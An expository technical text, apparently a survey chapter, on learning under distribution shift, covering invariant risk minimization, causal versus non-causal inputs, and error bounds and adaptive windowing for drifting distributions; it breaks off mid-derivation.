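Arjovsky and colleagues demonstrated the idea with coloured images of handwritten digits. The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but a random quarter of the labels are wrong, so a classifier that relies on shape can be right at most 75% of the time. Each digit is red or green, and the colour agrees with the label in 90% of cases in one training environment, 80% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. Judging by colour therefore gives an average accuracy of 85% in training and 10% in testing. A classifier trained in the ordinary way relied mainly on colour and did worse than chance in the test environment, while one trained with IRM relied mainly on shape.

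The condition rules out colour because the best predicted probability for a given colour is 90% in one training environment and 80% in the other, while for shape it is 75% in both. A classifier that outputs only labels would not reveal this difference, because following the colour is the best rule in both environments.

The exact condition is difficult to enforce, so the practical version of IRM uses a penalty. In each environment, the penalty is the square of the rate at which the risk changes when all outputs are multiplied by a common factor, measured at a factor of 1. In the linear example, the penalty for the predictor (X₁ + X₂)/2 is zero when g = 1. It is positive when g = 0.5, because increasing the outputs by 14% would reduce the error. The penalty for X₁ alone is zero in both environments.

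### How many environments are enough?

Inputs that are unstable individually can look stable in combination. Suppose two laboratory readings are Z₁ = g₁Y + noise and Z₂ = g₂Y + noise, again with independent noise of variance 1. The calibrations g₁ and g₂ are 1 and 0.5 in one training environment, and 0.5 and 1 in the other. Neither reading has a stable relation to Y, but their sum equals 1.5Y plus noise in both environments. A predictor based on X₁ and this sum satisfies IRM's condition exactly and has a training error of 0.47, compared with 1 for X₁ alone, so IRM selects it. If both calibrations become −1 in the target, the predictor's error rises to 4.7.

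A third training environment in which both calibrations are 1 would expose the problem, because the sum would then be 2Y plus noise. With k unstable readings, a weighted sum has k coefficients, and every environment after the first adds one equation that they must satisfy. A sum that satisfies them all therefore always exists if there are at most k environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) established a threshold of this kind for IRM in a linear setting. Images can have a great many unstable features, but datasets rarely come from more than a few environments.

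### Causal inputs against all inputs

In one of the first large comparisons, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) tested IRM and other methods on image datasets and found that none systematically beat ordinary training on the pooled data.

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, asked the more basic question of whether restricting a model to causal inputs helps at all. They collected 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and used existing research to classify the inputs. Of the 25 inputs for diabetes, four were clearly causal, including education and former smoking. A broader group of 17 "arguably causal" inputs also included obesity and diet, which influence diabetes but may also change after a diagnosis. Six, including high blood pressure, were more likely to be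 effects of diabetes. They trained models on some groups of people and tested them on others. In the diabetes task, the groups differed by race.

In all 16 tasks, models that used all inputs had the highest accuracy in both the source and the target, within statistical error. The broader causal group came second and the strictly causal inputs last. Causal inputs did not make accuracy more stable either. In 7 tasks, accuracy fell significantly less from source to target with all inputs than with the strictly causal ones. Adding effects of the label to the causal inputs improved target accuracy in all five tasks where such effects were available. IRM and four similar methods never improved on ordinary models trained on the broader causal group, and ICP found causes in only one of six tasks.

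Some of the strictly causal models had very few inputs. For two tasks on intensive care, Nastl and Hardt counted only 5 of 7,491 inputs as clearly causal, and in 7 of the 16 tasks the models with causal inputs often did little more than predict the most common label. The datasets may also lack some direct causes, in which case the theory gives no reason to expect stability. Nastl and Hardt conclude that the theory's conditions are unlikely to hold in data of this kind, though they do not dispute the theory itself. They also point out that causal effects vary from place to place. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but had much less effect in California.

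Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the study did not check whether the causal inputs were stable. They examined the three tasks with the largest gaps between causal and all inputs. Many inputs classified as causal, such as race in the income task, were among those whose relation to the label changed most, while many non-causal inputs changed little or not at all in this respect. They attribute this to misclassified inputs or unmeasured confounders. A third possible explanation is that they examined inputs one at a time, and a single cause's relation to the label can change when other causes change, even if the label's relation to the full set of causes is stable.

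Machlanski and colleagues also simulated data from the equation

y = ax + s·(b · r) + noise,

where x is the causal input, r is a vector of inputs they call non-causal, and a and b are fixed. In training, s = 1. When s stayed at 1 in the test, the model with all inputs did better, and when s became −1, the model with only x did. But y depends on r in this equation just as it does on x, so the simulation is really about dropping unstable inputs, whether or not they are causes. It also does not address how often such reversals occur in practice. The reply gives a plausible explanation of Nastl and Hardt's results, but it offers no real dataset on which causal inputs win.

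### Hidden variables

Reddy and colleagues attribute the shift to hidden confounders, unobserved variables that influence both the inputs and the label. If the distribution of a hidden confounder differs between environments, P(X), P(Y), P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) can all change at once. The relation between X and Y remains stable only given the confounder, which the learner cannot observe. In one of their simulations, Y rises with X in every environment, but a regression on the pooled data gives a negative slope, and IRM gives a similarly wrong result.

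Hidden variables also help explain why non-causal inputs can be useful. In the earlier smoking example, a model that uses only age predicts a risk of 11% in a target where the true risk is 6.5%, because fewer people smoke there. Suppose the data also record stained fingers, which 80% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers have. With this input, the model predicts a risk of 18.7% for people with stained fingers and 6.8% for everyone else. Fewer people in the target have stained fingers, so the average prediction there falls to 8.3%. Stained fingers do not cause the illness, but including them removes more than half of the error in the average.

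Reddy and colleagues conclude that models should learn relations specific to each environment as well as stable ones. In their simulation, adding summary statistics of each environment's inputs, such as the mean and standard deviation of X, recovered the correct direction of the relation between X and Y. Adding an input that carried information about the confounder improved predictions further. But such inputs may also be unstable. For example, if fingers in the target environment were stained by a common dye rather than by tobacco, the model would overestimate the risk.

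### Choosing with a few target labels

A few labelled target examples can help decide whether to keep an input. Kostin and colleagues consider predicting skin cancer from its causes and symptoms in a patient population whose range of skin tones differs from that of the source population. One symptom is known to depend on skin tone, and another may or may not. They use the target labels to choose between two models trained on the source, one that uses only the causes and one that also uses the doubtful symptom.

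For linear regression with enough source data and a limited shift in the inputs, Kostin and colleagues proved that the number of target labels needed is of order

log(number of candidates) / Δ,

where Δ is the smallest gap in target risk between the best candidate and any other. Simply choosing the candidate with the lowest error on the target sample may require a number of order 1/Δ². Their procedure therefore works in steps. It first discards candidates whose predictions differ too much from those of a model trained on the target labels alone, which prevents the source data from doing serious harm. It then repeatedly combines the remaining candidates and discards those that differ too much from the combination.

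They also proved that, up to constants, no algorithm can reliably succeed with fewer labels, even with two candidates and unlimited source data. In the linear example, the gap between using both inputs and using X₁ alone is 2.5 when g = −1 and 0.38 when g = 0.8, so choosing between them takes roughly six to seven times as many labels when g = 0.8. Large shifts, where stable inputs offer the most protection, are therefore also the easiest to detect.

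## How accurate can a learner be when the distribution changes slowly?

Under gradual change, every part of the distribution may move, so the relation between inputs and labels may also change in the long run. The learner can rely only on recent examples being similar to the next one. It must train on enough examples to average out chance differences, but not so many that most are out of date. With the best number of examples, the excess risk is of order (dΔ)^(1/3), where d is the VC dimension and Δ is the drift rate. A longer history does not reduce this error, but the error can be much smaller if the labels contain no noise or the change follows a known pattern.

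### One example per step

At each step t, the learner receives one labelled example drawn from P_t, independently of the others. Consecutive distributions are at most Δ apart. After T steps, the learner chooses a predictor for P_{T+1}. The best predictor in the class for P_{T+1} may differ from the best one for P_T.

The model goes back to Helmbold and Long's *Tracking Drifting Concepts Using Random Examples* (1991), whose full version is *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements* (1994). In their model, the inputs always come from the same distribution, and the labels follow a function in the class that changes on at most a share Δ of the inputs per step. According to Mohri and Muñoz Medina, Peter Bartlett introduced a more general model in 1992, in which the whole joint distribution of inputs and labels can drift and the labels can be noisy.

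Barve and Long (1996), in *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions*, proved that a learner in Bartlett's model can keep its excess risk below ε if the drift rate Δ is at most of order ε³/(d log(1/ε)), and that no learner can do so in general if Δ is above the order of ε³/d. Long (1999), in *The Complexity of Learning According to Two Models of a Drifting Environment*, removed the logarithm from the first limit, so the two limits agree up to constants. For an excess risk of 1% and d = 10, the tolerable drift rate is of order 0.0000001 per example.

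These results assume that the sequence of distributions is fixed before the learner sees any data, so they do not cover a spammer who rewrites messages in response to the filter, even if each change is small.

### The best window

Suppose the learner picks the predictor with the fewest mistakes on the r most recent examples. If the distribution were constant, the predictor's excess risk would be of order √(d/r). Drift adds a second error because, as in the bound for the whole history, the examples come from distributions that are on average at most (r + 1)Δ/2 away from the distribution of the next example.

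The predictor that the learner picks may look better than it is by this amount, and the best predictor may look worse than it is by the same amount. The total drift error is therefore at most (r + 1)Δ, or roughly rΔ. With all constants set to 1,

excess risk ≤ √(d/r) + rΔ.

Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives

r = (d/(4Δ²))^(1/3), with a minimum of 1.89 · (dΔ)^(1/3).

For d = 10 and Δ = 0.00001, the best window is about 2,900 examples. Over that window, the distribution can move by at most 0.029 in total variation distance.

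| Window r | Statistical error √(d/r) | Drift error rΔ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290 | 0.186 | 0.003 | 0.19 |
| 1,450 | 0.083 | 0.015 | 0.098 |
| 2,900 | 0.059 | 0.029 | 0.088 |
| 5,800 | 0.042 | 0.058 | 0.10 |
| 29,000 | 0.019 | 0.290 | 0.31 |

A window that is wrong by a factor of two raises the bound by less than 15%, while one that is wrong by a factor of ten at least doubles it. A window that is too long raises the bound more than one that is too short by the same factor, because the drift error grows in proportion to r and the statistical error shrinks only with the square root of r. Choosing the window by this formula requires Δ, which a learner rarely knows.

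Mohri and Muñoz Medina proved a version of this bound in which Δ limits the discrepancy between consecutive distributions instead of their total variation distance. If the loss is at most 1 and the statistical error is at most C√(d/r), then with probability at least 1 − δ

excess risk ≤ 3 · ((C + C′)/2)^(2/3) · (dΔ)^(1/3) + Δ, where C′ = 2√( ln(2/δ) / (2d) ).

The bound includes C′ so that it holds with high probability. When C + C′ = 1, the first term equals the earlier 1.89 · (dΔ)^(1/3). With C = 1 and 95% confidence, C′ is 0.86 and the bound in the example rises from 0.088 to 0.13.

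The same data may have a smaller drift rate Δ when drift is measured by discrepancy. For the clinic's two rules, Δ is ten times smaller, which lowers the bound by a factor of 2.2 and makes the best window 4.6 times as long. The clinic can then safely use older records, because much of the change in its patients does not affect how well the two rules perform.

A window gives equal weight to every example inside it and none to older ones. Helmbold and Long asked whether gradually decreasing weights would do significantly better. With weights w_t that sum to 1, the two error terms become √(d · Σ w_t²) and 2Δ times the weighted average age of the examples. Weights that decay exponentially with age give the same minimum as the window, 1.89 · (dΔ)^(1/3). The weights that minimise the sum of the two terms decrease linearly with age to zero, and they improve the bound by only 4%.

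Weights can help more when the drift is uneven and the learner has information about it. Mohri and Muñoz Medina propose weighting past data by its discrepancy from the present distribution. In a small simulation with two inputs, their method had a lower error than either a plain average over the whole history or an average over the last 100 steps. However, they gave it the true discrepancies, which are unknown in practice.

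### More examples per day

The length of the history does not appear in the bound. Once the learner has 2,900 examples, another million older ones will not bring the bound below 0.088, because the learner uses only the most recent 2,900. For a fixed distribution, by contrast, a million examples would reduce √(d/n) to 0.003.

Halving the error requires one-eighth as much drift between consecutive examples, which a learner can often achieve by collecting examples more frequently. Helmbold and Long suggest this reading of their results and give the example of an assembly line whose machines slowly drift out of alignment. Inspecting a product may be expensive or destroy it, so it matters how many inspections the factory needs.

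Suppose the distribution of products changes by at most 0.01 per day and the factory inspects 1,000 products a day, evenly spaced. Then Δ = 0.00001, and for d = 10 the bound is again 0.088, with a window of about three days. With 8,000 inspections a day, Δ is eight times smaller and the bound falls to 0.044. The best window now contains four times as many products but covers only a day and a half. If the machines did not drift, four times as many inspections would halve the error.

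### Why no learner can do better

A simple construction shows that no learner can avoid the cube root, whether or not it trains on a window. The inputs fall into d groups of equal probability, and the class contains every way of assigning one label to each group, so its VC dimension is d. Until the last r steps, all labels are coin flips. During those steps, the probability of label 1 in each group either rises or falls from one half by Δ per step, and a separate coin toss decides the direction for each group.

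Consecutive distributions are then at most Δ apart, and at the end the more common label in each group has a probability of 1/2 + rΔ. To predict well, the learner must find out which label that is. The labels from before the drift carry no information about it, which leaves about r/d examples per group. Detecting a bias of size b in a coin takes on the order of 1/b² tosses, so the direction remains in doubt as long as

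r/d < 1/(rΔ)², which means r < (d/Δ²)^(1/3).

In a group where the learner picks the wrong label, its error rate is 2rΔ higher than necessary. When r is close to the limit, this excess is of order (dΔ)^(1/3), the same order as in the upper bound.

For d = 10, Δ = 0.00001 and r = 2,900, each group has about 290 useful examples, and the bias reaches 0.029 only at the end. Even the best way of combining these examples gives the wrong direction about 28% of the time, so the expected excess risk is at least 0.28 · 2 · 0.029 = 0.016 for any learner. Waiting does not help, because the labels can then drift back to coin flips and drift again in new random directions.

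Mazzetto and Upfal proved a more general lower bound that does not require the distance to grow evenly. Let Δ_r be any limit on how far the distributions of the last r steps may be from the current one. If the minimum of √(d/r) + Δ_r over all window sizes r is below 1/3, then for every algorithm there is a sequence of distributions within the limit for which, with probability at least 1/8, the excess risk is at least of the order of this minimum. So in the worst case, no other way of using old data can improve on a well-chosen window by more than a constant factor.

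### Labels without noise

The construction depends on labels so noisy that each one carries almost no information. Learning is easier if the labels always follow some function in the class, even though that function changes. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) studies this case when P(X) is fixed and the function changes on at most a share Δ of the inputs per step. The achievable error is then of order √(dΔ).

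To see where the square root comes from, consider first a function that does not change. A classifier with an error rate of ε predicts all of m examples correctly with a probability of only (1 − ε)^m, or about e^(−εm). Ruling out the bad classifiers therefore takes a number of examples of order d/ε, up to a logarithm, instead of d/ε². The statistical error shrinks like d/r, and with constants set to 1 again

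error ≤ d/r + rΔ,

which is lowest at r = √(d/Δ), where it equals 2√(dΔ).

When dΔ = 0.0001, √(dΔ) is 0.01, compared with 0.046 for (dΔ)^(1/3). Halving the error now requires drift to be four times slower instead of eight times slower. For d = 10 and Δ = 0.00001, the best window shrinks from 2,900 to 1,000 examples, because the learner needs less data and can leave out older examples, whose labels are more likely to be outdated.

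Since the function changes, there may be no function in the class that fits all 1,000 labels. The current function disagrees with the label from k steps ago with probability at most kΔ, so the expected number of disagreements over the window is at most about 5. Helmbold and Long therefore choose the function with the fewest disagreements. They proved that a function with a high error rate is unlikely to have so few, which gives the rate √(dΔ) up to a logarithmic factor. Hanneke and colleagues credit Long with removing that factor.

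This improvement does not require a fixed P(X). Long also allowed the input distribution to change gradually. *Tracking a Drifting Concept in a Changing Environment* (1998) likewise lets both the inputs and the labelling function drift, and describes an algorithm whose error is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. The improvement depends on the labels being free of noise and on the class containing the function that generates them. Both conditions are hard to meet in practice. For example, two patients can have the same test result when only one of them is ill, so no function of the test result labels every patient correctly.

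Even without noise, the error cannot fall to zero. Helmbold and Long illustrate this with a water truck driving along a dusty road. The truck is either spraying water or empty, and both are equally likely. Each minute someone picks a random point on the road, and we have to predict whether it is wet. Points ahead of the truck are dry either way, so our prediction for the first point picked behind it has a 50% chance of being wrong. Once we have seen that point, we know whether the truck is spraying and make no more mistakes.

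With d trucks on d roads, there are d such secrets to discover. Suppose the trucks together pass a share Δ of all the points per step. After t = √(d/Δ) steps, they have passed a share √(dΔ) of the points, and on average only 0.5 earlier observations per road had landed behind its truck. For d = 10 and Δ = 0.00001, a new point has a 1% chance of being behind a truck. In about 61% of these cases, it is the first such point on its road, and the prediction is then wrong half the time. Any learner therefore has an error rate of at least 0.003 at that step. The limit is a square root, rather than the cube root for the noisy coins, because a single observation is enough to reveal each road's secret.

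If Δ stays constant, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of predictions. Hanneke and colleagues proved that the share of mistakes can fall towards zero if the average drift per step also falls towards zero. They showed that this condition is also necessary for straight lines through the origin when the inputs are spread evenly around a circle.

### The cost of computation

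These rates do not account for computing time. Finding the function with the fewest disagreements can be impractical even for simple classes, and for most classes the best guarantees apply only to methods that do this. Finding a function that fits all the labels, when one exists, is often much easier. Helmbold and Long therefore repeatedly draw small random samples from the window, fit each sample perfectly if possible, and keep the function with the fewest disagreements on the whole window. With high probability, this function has at most 7d + 1 times the minimum number of disagreements.

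The shortcut raises the error to the order of d√Δ. For d = 10 and Δ = 0.00001, this is 0.032 instead of 0.01. A faster method that Crammer and colleagues proposed in 2010 for linear classifiers has a mistake rate of order (dΔ)^(1/4), or 0.1. Hanneke and colleagues gave a polynomial-time algorithm that reaches the order of √(dΔ), or 0.01, for linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, but the proof requires inputs spread uniformly over a sphere. All these rates omit logarithmic factors.

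### Change that follows a pattern

A drift rate limits the size of each step but not its direction. The worst case for a window is a distribution that keeps moving away from its past, because the steps then add up. Mazzetto and Upfal give an example in which they don't. Two small regions of inputs alternate, so that at each past step one of them has labels opposite to its current ones. Consecutive distributions differ by Δ, but none is more than Δ away from the current one. A learner can therefore use the entire history, and its error is of order Δ + √(d/T). In the running example, this approaches the order of 0.00001 with enough data, although the drift rate alone would only justify a bound of 0.088.

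Steady movement in one direction can also help the learner. Freund and Mansour studied this kind of change in 1997, and Mazzetto and Upfal describe Freund and Mansour's algorithm as a refinement for rapid shifts with a constant direction. If the probability of every event changes by a constant amount per step, then so does the risk of every predictor. The learner can therefore fit a line to a predictor's past losses and extend it to the next step, instead of averaging the losses.

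Fitting a line gives the newest example a weight of about 4/r, and the weights decrease steadily to −2/r for the oldest. The negative weights correct for the change since the older examples were drawn. This doubles the statistical error to 2√(d/r) but removes the drift error, so the window can be as long as the trend lasts. A trend at the full rate Δ can last at most 1/Δ steps, because two distributions cannot be more than 1 apart. With r = 1/Δ, the error is 2√(dΔ), or 0.02 in the example, even if the labels are noisy.

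Changes may also be large but rare. Mazzetto and Upfal mention special bounds for this case, including work by Bartlett, Ben-David and Kulkarni (2000). Suppose the labels contain no noise and the function changes completely once every 100,000 steps, so the average change per step is 0.00001, as before. A learner that detects the change and starts again has an error of about d/m after m new examples. For d = 10, this averages to about 0.001 over the whole period. If the same amount of change is spread evenly, the error is of order 0.01.

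All of these gains are lost if the pattern does not continue. Suppose the clinic learns each patient's true condition after the visit, and the prevalence rises steadily from 10% to 30% over 2,000 patients. The clinic can estimate the current prevalence by averaging over the most recent patients. The best window is about 350 patients, with a typical error of 3.0 percentage points, partly because the average lags behind the rise. A line fitted to all 2,000 patients reduces the typical error to 1.9 points. But if the rise stopped at 25% after 1,500 patients, then on average the line would give 27.8%, while the last 350 patients would give the correct 25%.

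## What if the speed of change is unknown or uneven?

The best window depends on the drift rate, which a learner rarely knows and often cannot estimate. The learner can still come within a constant factor of the best window's error bound by comparing recent examples with slightly older ones. If change is uneven, one can assume a limit on the total change instead of on each step. The worst-case error is then on the order of the cube root of the average change per step. This error is smaller if the distribution changes only a few times, or if small errors in the predictor add very little to the risk.

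### Drift that leaves no trace

Suppose a learner receives one label per step and no inputs. In one scenario, every label is a fair coin toss, so the distribution never changes. In another, someone tossed a fair coin for every step in advance, and each label is certain to match its toss, so the distribution changes completely at about half of the steps. Any sequence of labels is equally likely in both scenarios, so the learner cannot distinguish a drift rate of 0 from a drift rate of 1 using the labels.

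A learner could assume a high drift rate to be safe, but it would then discard useful data whenever the distribution changes more slowly or not at all.

### Doubling the window

Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm starts with a window of r = 1 example and doubles r until the older data look different. Let D(r) be the largest difference, over all predictors in the class, between the average loss on the last r examples and on the last 2r. Let S(r) be an upper bound on the statistical error with r examples, which is of order √(d/r) for classifiers. If D(r) is at most 4S(r), chance could explain the difference, so the learner doubles r and tests again. If D(r) is larger, or if fewer than 2r examples exist, the learner stops and trains on the last r. A history of 10,000 examples requires at most 13 tests.

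Doubling the window lowers the statistical error by about 29%. It raises the drift error by at most the discrepancy between the two windows' average distributions. D(r) estimates this discrepancy to within about 1.7·S(r), so if the test passes, the discrepancy is at most 5.7·S(r). Mazzetto and Upfal's bound multiplies the statistical error by 21, so doubling the window lowers that term by about 6.2·S(r), which is more than the drift error can rise.

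If the test fails, the discrepancy is more than 2S(r), so at least one distribution in the last 2r steps is more than S(r) away from the current one. Any longer window would include that distribution, so the window's worst-case drift error would be at least comparable to the statistical error at r. Stopping at r therefore increases the error by at most a constant factor. This factor is roughly 20 in the proof, so the guarantee covers only the order of the error.

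The learner must compute D(r), which involves a search over the whole class. If the class consists of classifiers and contains the opposite of each of its members, the learner can instead reverse the labels of the newer half of the 2r examples and find the lowest error rate e that any classifier in the class achieves on all of them. D(r) is then 1/2 − e. If nothing has changed, the reversed labels contradict the others, and no classifier has an error rate much below 1/2. If every label switched between the two halves, the reversal makes them consistent, and e can fall to 0. Finding the best classifier exactly takes too long for many classes, but approximating D(r) to within a factor α worsens the guarantee by a factor of order α² at most.

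In the earlier example of two alternating regions, the algorithm beats the cube-root rate without taking the pattern as input. The last r and the last 2r examples contain nearly the same mixture of labelling rules, so the algorithm can keep enlarging its window. The classifiers are thresholds in either direction, which have a VC dimension of 2. For Δ = 0.001 and a million examples, the error is therefore of order 0.001 + √(2/1,000,000) = 0.0024. A learner that chose its window from Δ alone would use the last 79 examples and have an error bound of 0.24.

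The algorithm finds a good window but does not measure the remaining error. Zaichyk (2025), in *Learning under Distributional Drift*, studied how well performance on past data predicts performance at the next step. The gap between the two can be of order 1/√T + C/T, where C is the total change in the distribution over T steps, measured by the Fisher-Rao distance. If the average change per step stays constant, more data reduce only the first term. Zaichyk also proved that the record of past performance may not be enough to identify an effect of order C/T.

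### Many examples from each period

If each period supplies many labelled examples, such as all of a hospital's cases in a month, the learner can estimate the discrepancy between periods and weight old data accordingly. Mansour and colleagues had proposed reweighting a source sample to minimise its estimated discrepancy from a target. Mazzetto and Upfal describe how Mohri and Muñoz Medina, and later Awasthi, Cortes and Mohri (2023), applied discrepancy weighting to drift. These methods set the weights to balance the estimated discrepancies against the statistical error.

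Suppose d = 10 and each of the last three months has 1,000 examples. An epidemic occurred in the middle month, so its discrepancy from the latest month is 0.3, while the oldest month's is 0.01. If we set the constants to 1 and count each discrepancy twice, as before, the error terms are as follows.

| Weights (latest, middle, oldest) | Statistical error | Drift error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.10 |
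| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0.071 | 0.300 | 0.37 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.058 | 0.207 | 0.26 |
| 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 0.071 | 0.010 | 0.08 |

Weights can exclude the epidemic data while keeping earlier data, which a window cannot do. With 1,000 examples, the estimated discrepancies have statistical errors of order 0.1, small enough to identify the epidemic but too large to tell a discrepancy of 0.01 from one of 0.05.

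*Best-Effort Adaptation* (2023) proves an error bound for weighted examples from two distributions and shows that the bound's discrepancy term is tight. In *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization*, Brock and Nagler (2026) point out that the method of Awasthi and colleagues also requires the near future to differ very little from the recent past, which past data cannot guarantee.

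### A budget for the total change

A drift rate describes uneven change poorly. If the distribution stays constant except for one complete change, Δ has to be 1, and the bound is empty. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, replaced the drift rate with a *variation budget* V, which limits only the total change:

Σ_t max over h of |R_t(h) − R_{t−1}(h)| ≤ V.

The budget allows one large jump, many small steps or any mixture of the two. Since the best predictor can change, Besbes and colleagues measure success by *dynamic regret*,

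Σ_t [ R_t(h_t) − min over h of R_t(h) ],

where h_t is the predictor that the learner uses at step t. Much of the earlier work on online learning compared the learner with the best single predictor for the whole period, which can be a weak standard. Suppose a quantity is 0 in the first half of the period and 1 in the second. The best constant forecast is 1/2, with a squared error of 1/4 at every step. A learner that always forecasts 1/2 has no regret by the weaker standard, but its dynamic regret is T/4.

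Besbes and colleagues considered losses that are convex in the parameters and a learner that sees a noisy gradient at each step. They proved that the lowest dynamic regret such a learner can guarantee is of order V^(1/3)T^(2/3). Dividing by T gives a regret per step of order (V/T)^(1/3), again a cube root. If the change is even, V/T is the drift rate Δ. The table shows the result for T = 10,000 with constants set to 1.

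| Variation budget V | Average change per step | Dynamic regret | Regret per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 464 | 0.046 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 2,154 | 0.22 |

Increasing the amount of change a hundredfold raises the regret by a factor of only 4.6. The regret per step can fall to zero as T grows if V grows more slowly than T, but not if V grows in proportion to T.

Restarting an ordinary online learner every B steps is enough to reach this rate. In each batch of B steps, its regret against the best fixed predictor is of order √B, which adds up to T/√B over all batches. The best fixed predictor's loss in a batch exceeds the changing predictor's by at most 2B times the variation in that batch, or 2BV in total. Ignoring the factor of 2, the two terms are equal at B = (T/V)^(2/3), which is 464 steps for V = 1 and 22 steps for V = 100.

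The lower bound uses a construction similar to the coins with slowly changing probabilities. At the start of each block, a coin toss selects one of two loss functions so similar that the learner can barely tell them apart before the block ends.

### The cost of an abrupt change

Suppose a single change with a discrepancy of ε occurred m steps ago. With constants set to 1, training only on the new examples gives an error of √(d/m), while keeping the old ones adds an error of up to ε. Discarding the old data is therefore better once m exceeds about d/ε². For d = 10, that threshold is 40 examples after a change of 0.5 and 4,000 after a change of 0.05.

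Until the learner detects the change, it loses up to ε per step, or up to d/ε in total, which is 20 for the large change and 200 for the small one. The small change does less harm per step but more in total because it takes longer to detect. After the large change, the error falls to 0.1 with 1,000 new examples and to 0.01 with 100,000, no matter how much data the learner had before the change.

Mazzetto and Upfal's guarantee is of the same order, since the windows it compares with include one of m examples. But the conservative tests can delay the learner's reaction to a change. Apart from chance differences, even a complete reversal of labels cannot raise D(r) above 1/2. With S(r) = √(10/r), the test can fail only if 4√(10/r) is below 1/2, so the learner needs at least 640 new examples to detect the reversal.

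### Testing predictors instead of distributions

Huang and Wang (2023), in *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity*, also look for the longest acceptable window, but they compare trained predictors. Their algorithm trains one predictor on each candidate window. A window passes if, on the data of every shorter window, its predictor does no worse than the shorter window's predictor by more than a set tolerance. The learner uses the longest window that passes. A more efficient version also deletes data from before that window.

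Huang and Wang's test can ignore changes that do not affect which predictor is best. Suppose a quantity always averages 0 but becomes more volatile. The squared error of every forecast rises by the same amount, so 0 remains the best forecast and all past data remain useful. Discrepancy still reflects the rise, and a large enough rise would make Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm stop. Huang and Wang's test compares two predictors on the same examples, so the rise cancels out on average.

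Brock and Nagler analyse this case in *Beyond Discrepancy* (2026, not the 2024 paper of the same name). In their simulation, the variance rises from 0.12 to 2.72 over 200 steps and the discrepancy grows, but the best predictor stays the same and old data introduce no bias.

Huang and Wang's regret bound depends on J, the number of nearly constant segments in the sequence. A segment of k steps is nearly constant if the changes within it are at most of order √(d/k), which is too small to matter with only k examples. The dynamic regret is of order √(JTd), up to logarithms, and the algorithm does not need J or V as input. For T = 10,000 and d = 1, a single jump of size 1 gives two segments and a regret of about 141, compared with 464 for the worst sequence with V = 1.

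If the risk rises at least quadratically as the parameters move away from their best values, the regret is only of order J for a fixed d. The next table applies this result to Huang and Wang's single-parameter examples. In every row, the parameter's best value moves a total distance of about 100 over 10,000 steps.

| Movement of the best value | Segments J |
|---|---|
| By 0.01 per step, turning around every 22 steps | about 464 |
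| By 0.01 per step, turning around at every step | 1 |
| By 1 in each of the first 100 steps, then none | about 100 |
| By 0.1 every 10 steps, back and forth | about 100 |

A bound based only on the total distance gives about 464 in all four cases. In the second row, the best value never moves more than 0.01 from its starting point, so the learner can treat the data as constant.

Huang and Wang also tested the method on nurse staffing, using data on emergency department visits in New York City. Relying on data from more than six months ago cost twice as much as using only the previous week's data. Their method reduced costs by 3% to 64% relative to the alternatives they tried.

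### Restarts, windows and combinations

Restarts are simple, but a fixed schedule does not respond to the data. If nothing changes for 10,000 steps, a learner that restarts every 464 steps has a regret of about 464, compared with 100 for one that never restarts. If the distribution changes in the middle of a batch, the learner keeps outdated data until the next restart. The best schedule also depends on V. *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback* (2022) showed that a learner can achieve a regret of order V^(1/3)T^(2/3) + √T, up to logarithms, without knowing V, even if it observes only noisy values of the loss at the points it tries.

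Adaptive windows adjust to the data but require training several models at each step. If each candidate window is twice as long as the one before, the number of models grows only with the logarithm of the history's length.

Another approach keeps several learners with different starting times and gives more weight to those that have done well. Srikanth and Aggarwal (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Predictive Flow Matching under Distribution Drift*, use it for flow matching, a way of training generative models. With 10,000 rounds, at most 15 learners are active at once. In each round, the algorithm selects one of them at random in proportion to the weights. It then multiplies each learner's weight by

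1 + (average loss − learner's loss)/32,

where the losses lie between 0 and 1. If a learner's loss stays 0.2 below the average, its weight increases a hundredfold in about 740 rounds.

This algorithm doesn't need to know the amount of change either. Apart from logarithms and the errors of fitting and approximation, its regret is on the order of the number of changes plus one or 1 + T^(1/3)V^(2/3), whichever is smaller. Here V is how far the target distribution moves in total, in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. For T = 10,000 and V = 1, T^(1/3)V^(2/3) is 22, compared with 464 for V^(1/3)T^(2/3), although V measures something different in each expression.

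### When faster rates are possible

The lower rate is possible because flow matching uses squared loss. If the best predictor moves by a small distance κ, using the old one costs only about κ². The statistical error can also shrink like d/r instead of √(d/r). Brock and Nagler prove this kind of fast rate for weighted examples under three main conditions:

- A predictor whose risk is close to the minimum must make predictions close to those of the best predictor.
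- If two predictors differ under one of the distributions, they must differ by a comparable amount under all the others.
- The dependence between examples must fade quickly enough as the time between them grows.

Squared loss satisfies the first condition even with noisy labels. The coins from the cube-root construction violate it when the loss is the number of mistakes. At a bias of 0.029, two classifiers that disagree on every input have error rates that differ by only 0.058. The second condition can fail if an input that hardly varied in the past starts to vary a lot, because past data then contain little information about its effect.

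If the best predictor moves by at most κ per step, a window of r examples gives, with constants set to 1 and logarithms omitted,

excess risk ≤ d/r + (κr)².

The minimum is 1.89 · (dκ)^(2/3), which is the square of the earlier rate apart from the constant. For d = 10 and κ = 0.00001, the best window is about 3,700 examples and the bound is 0.004. The cube-root bound for the same numbers was 0.088. The two bounds are not strictly comparable, because the new one is on squared error instead of mistakes, and its κ measures the movement of the best predictor instead of that of the distribution.

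After an abrupt change, it can even help to keep some outdated examples. Suppose m examples have arrived since the change, and the old and new best predictors differ by a mean squared distance of a. A window of r ≥ m examples then has a bound of

d/r + a(1 − m/r)².

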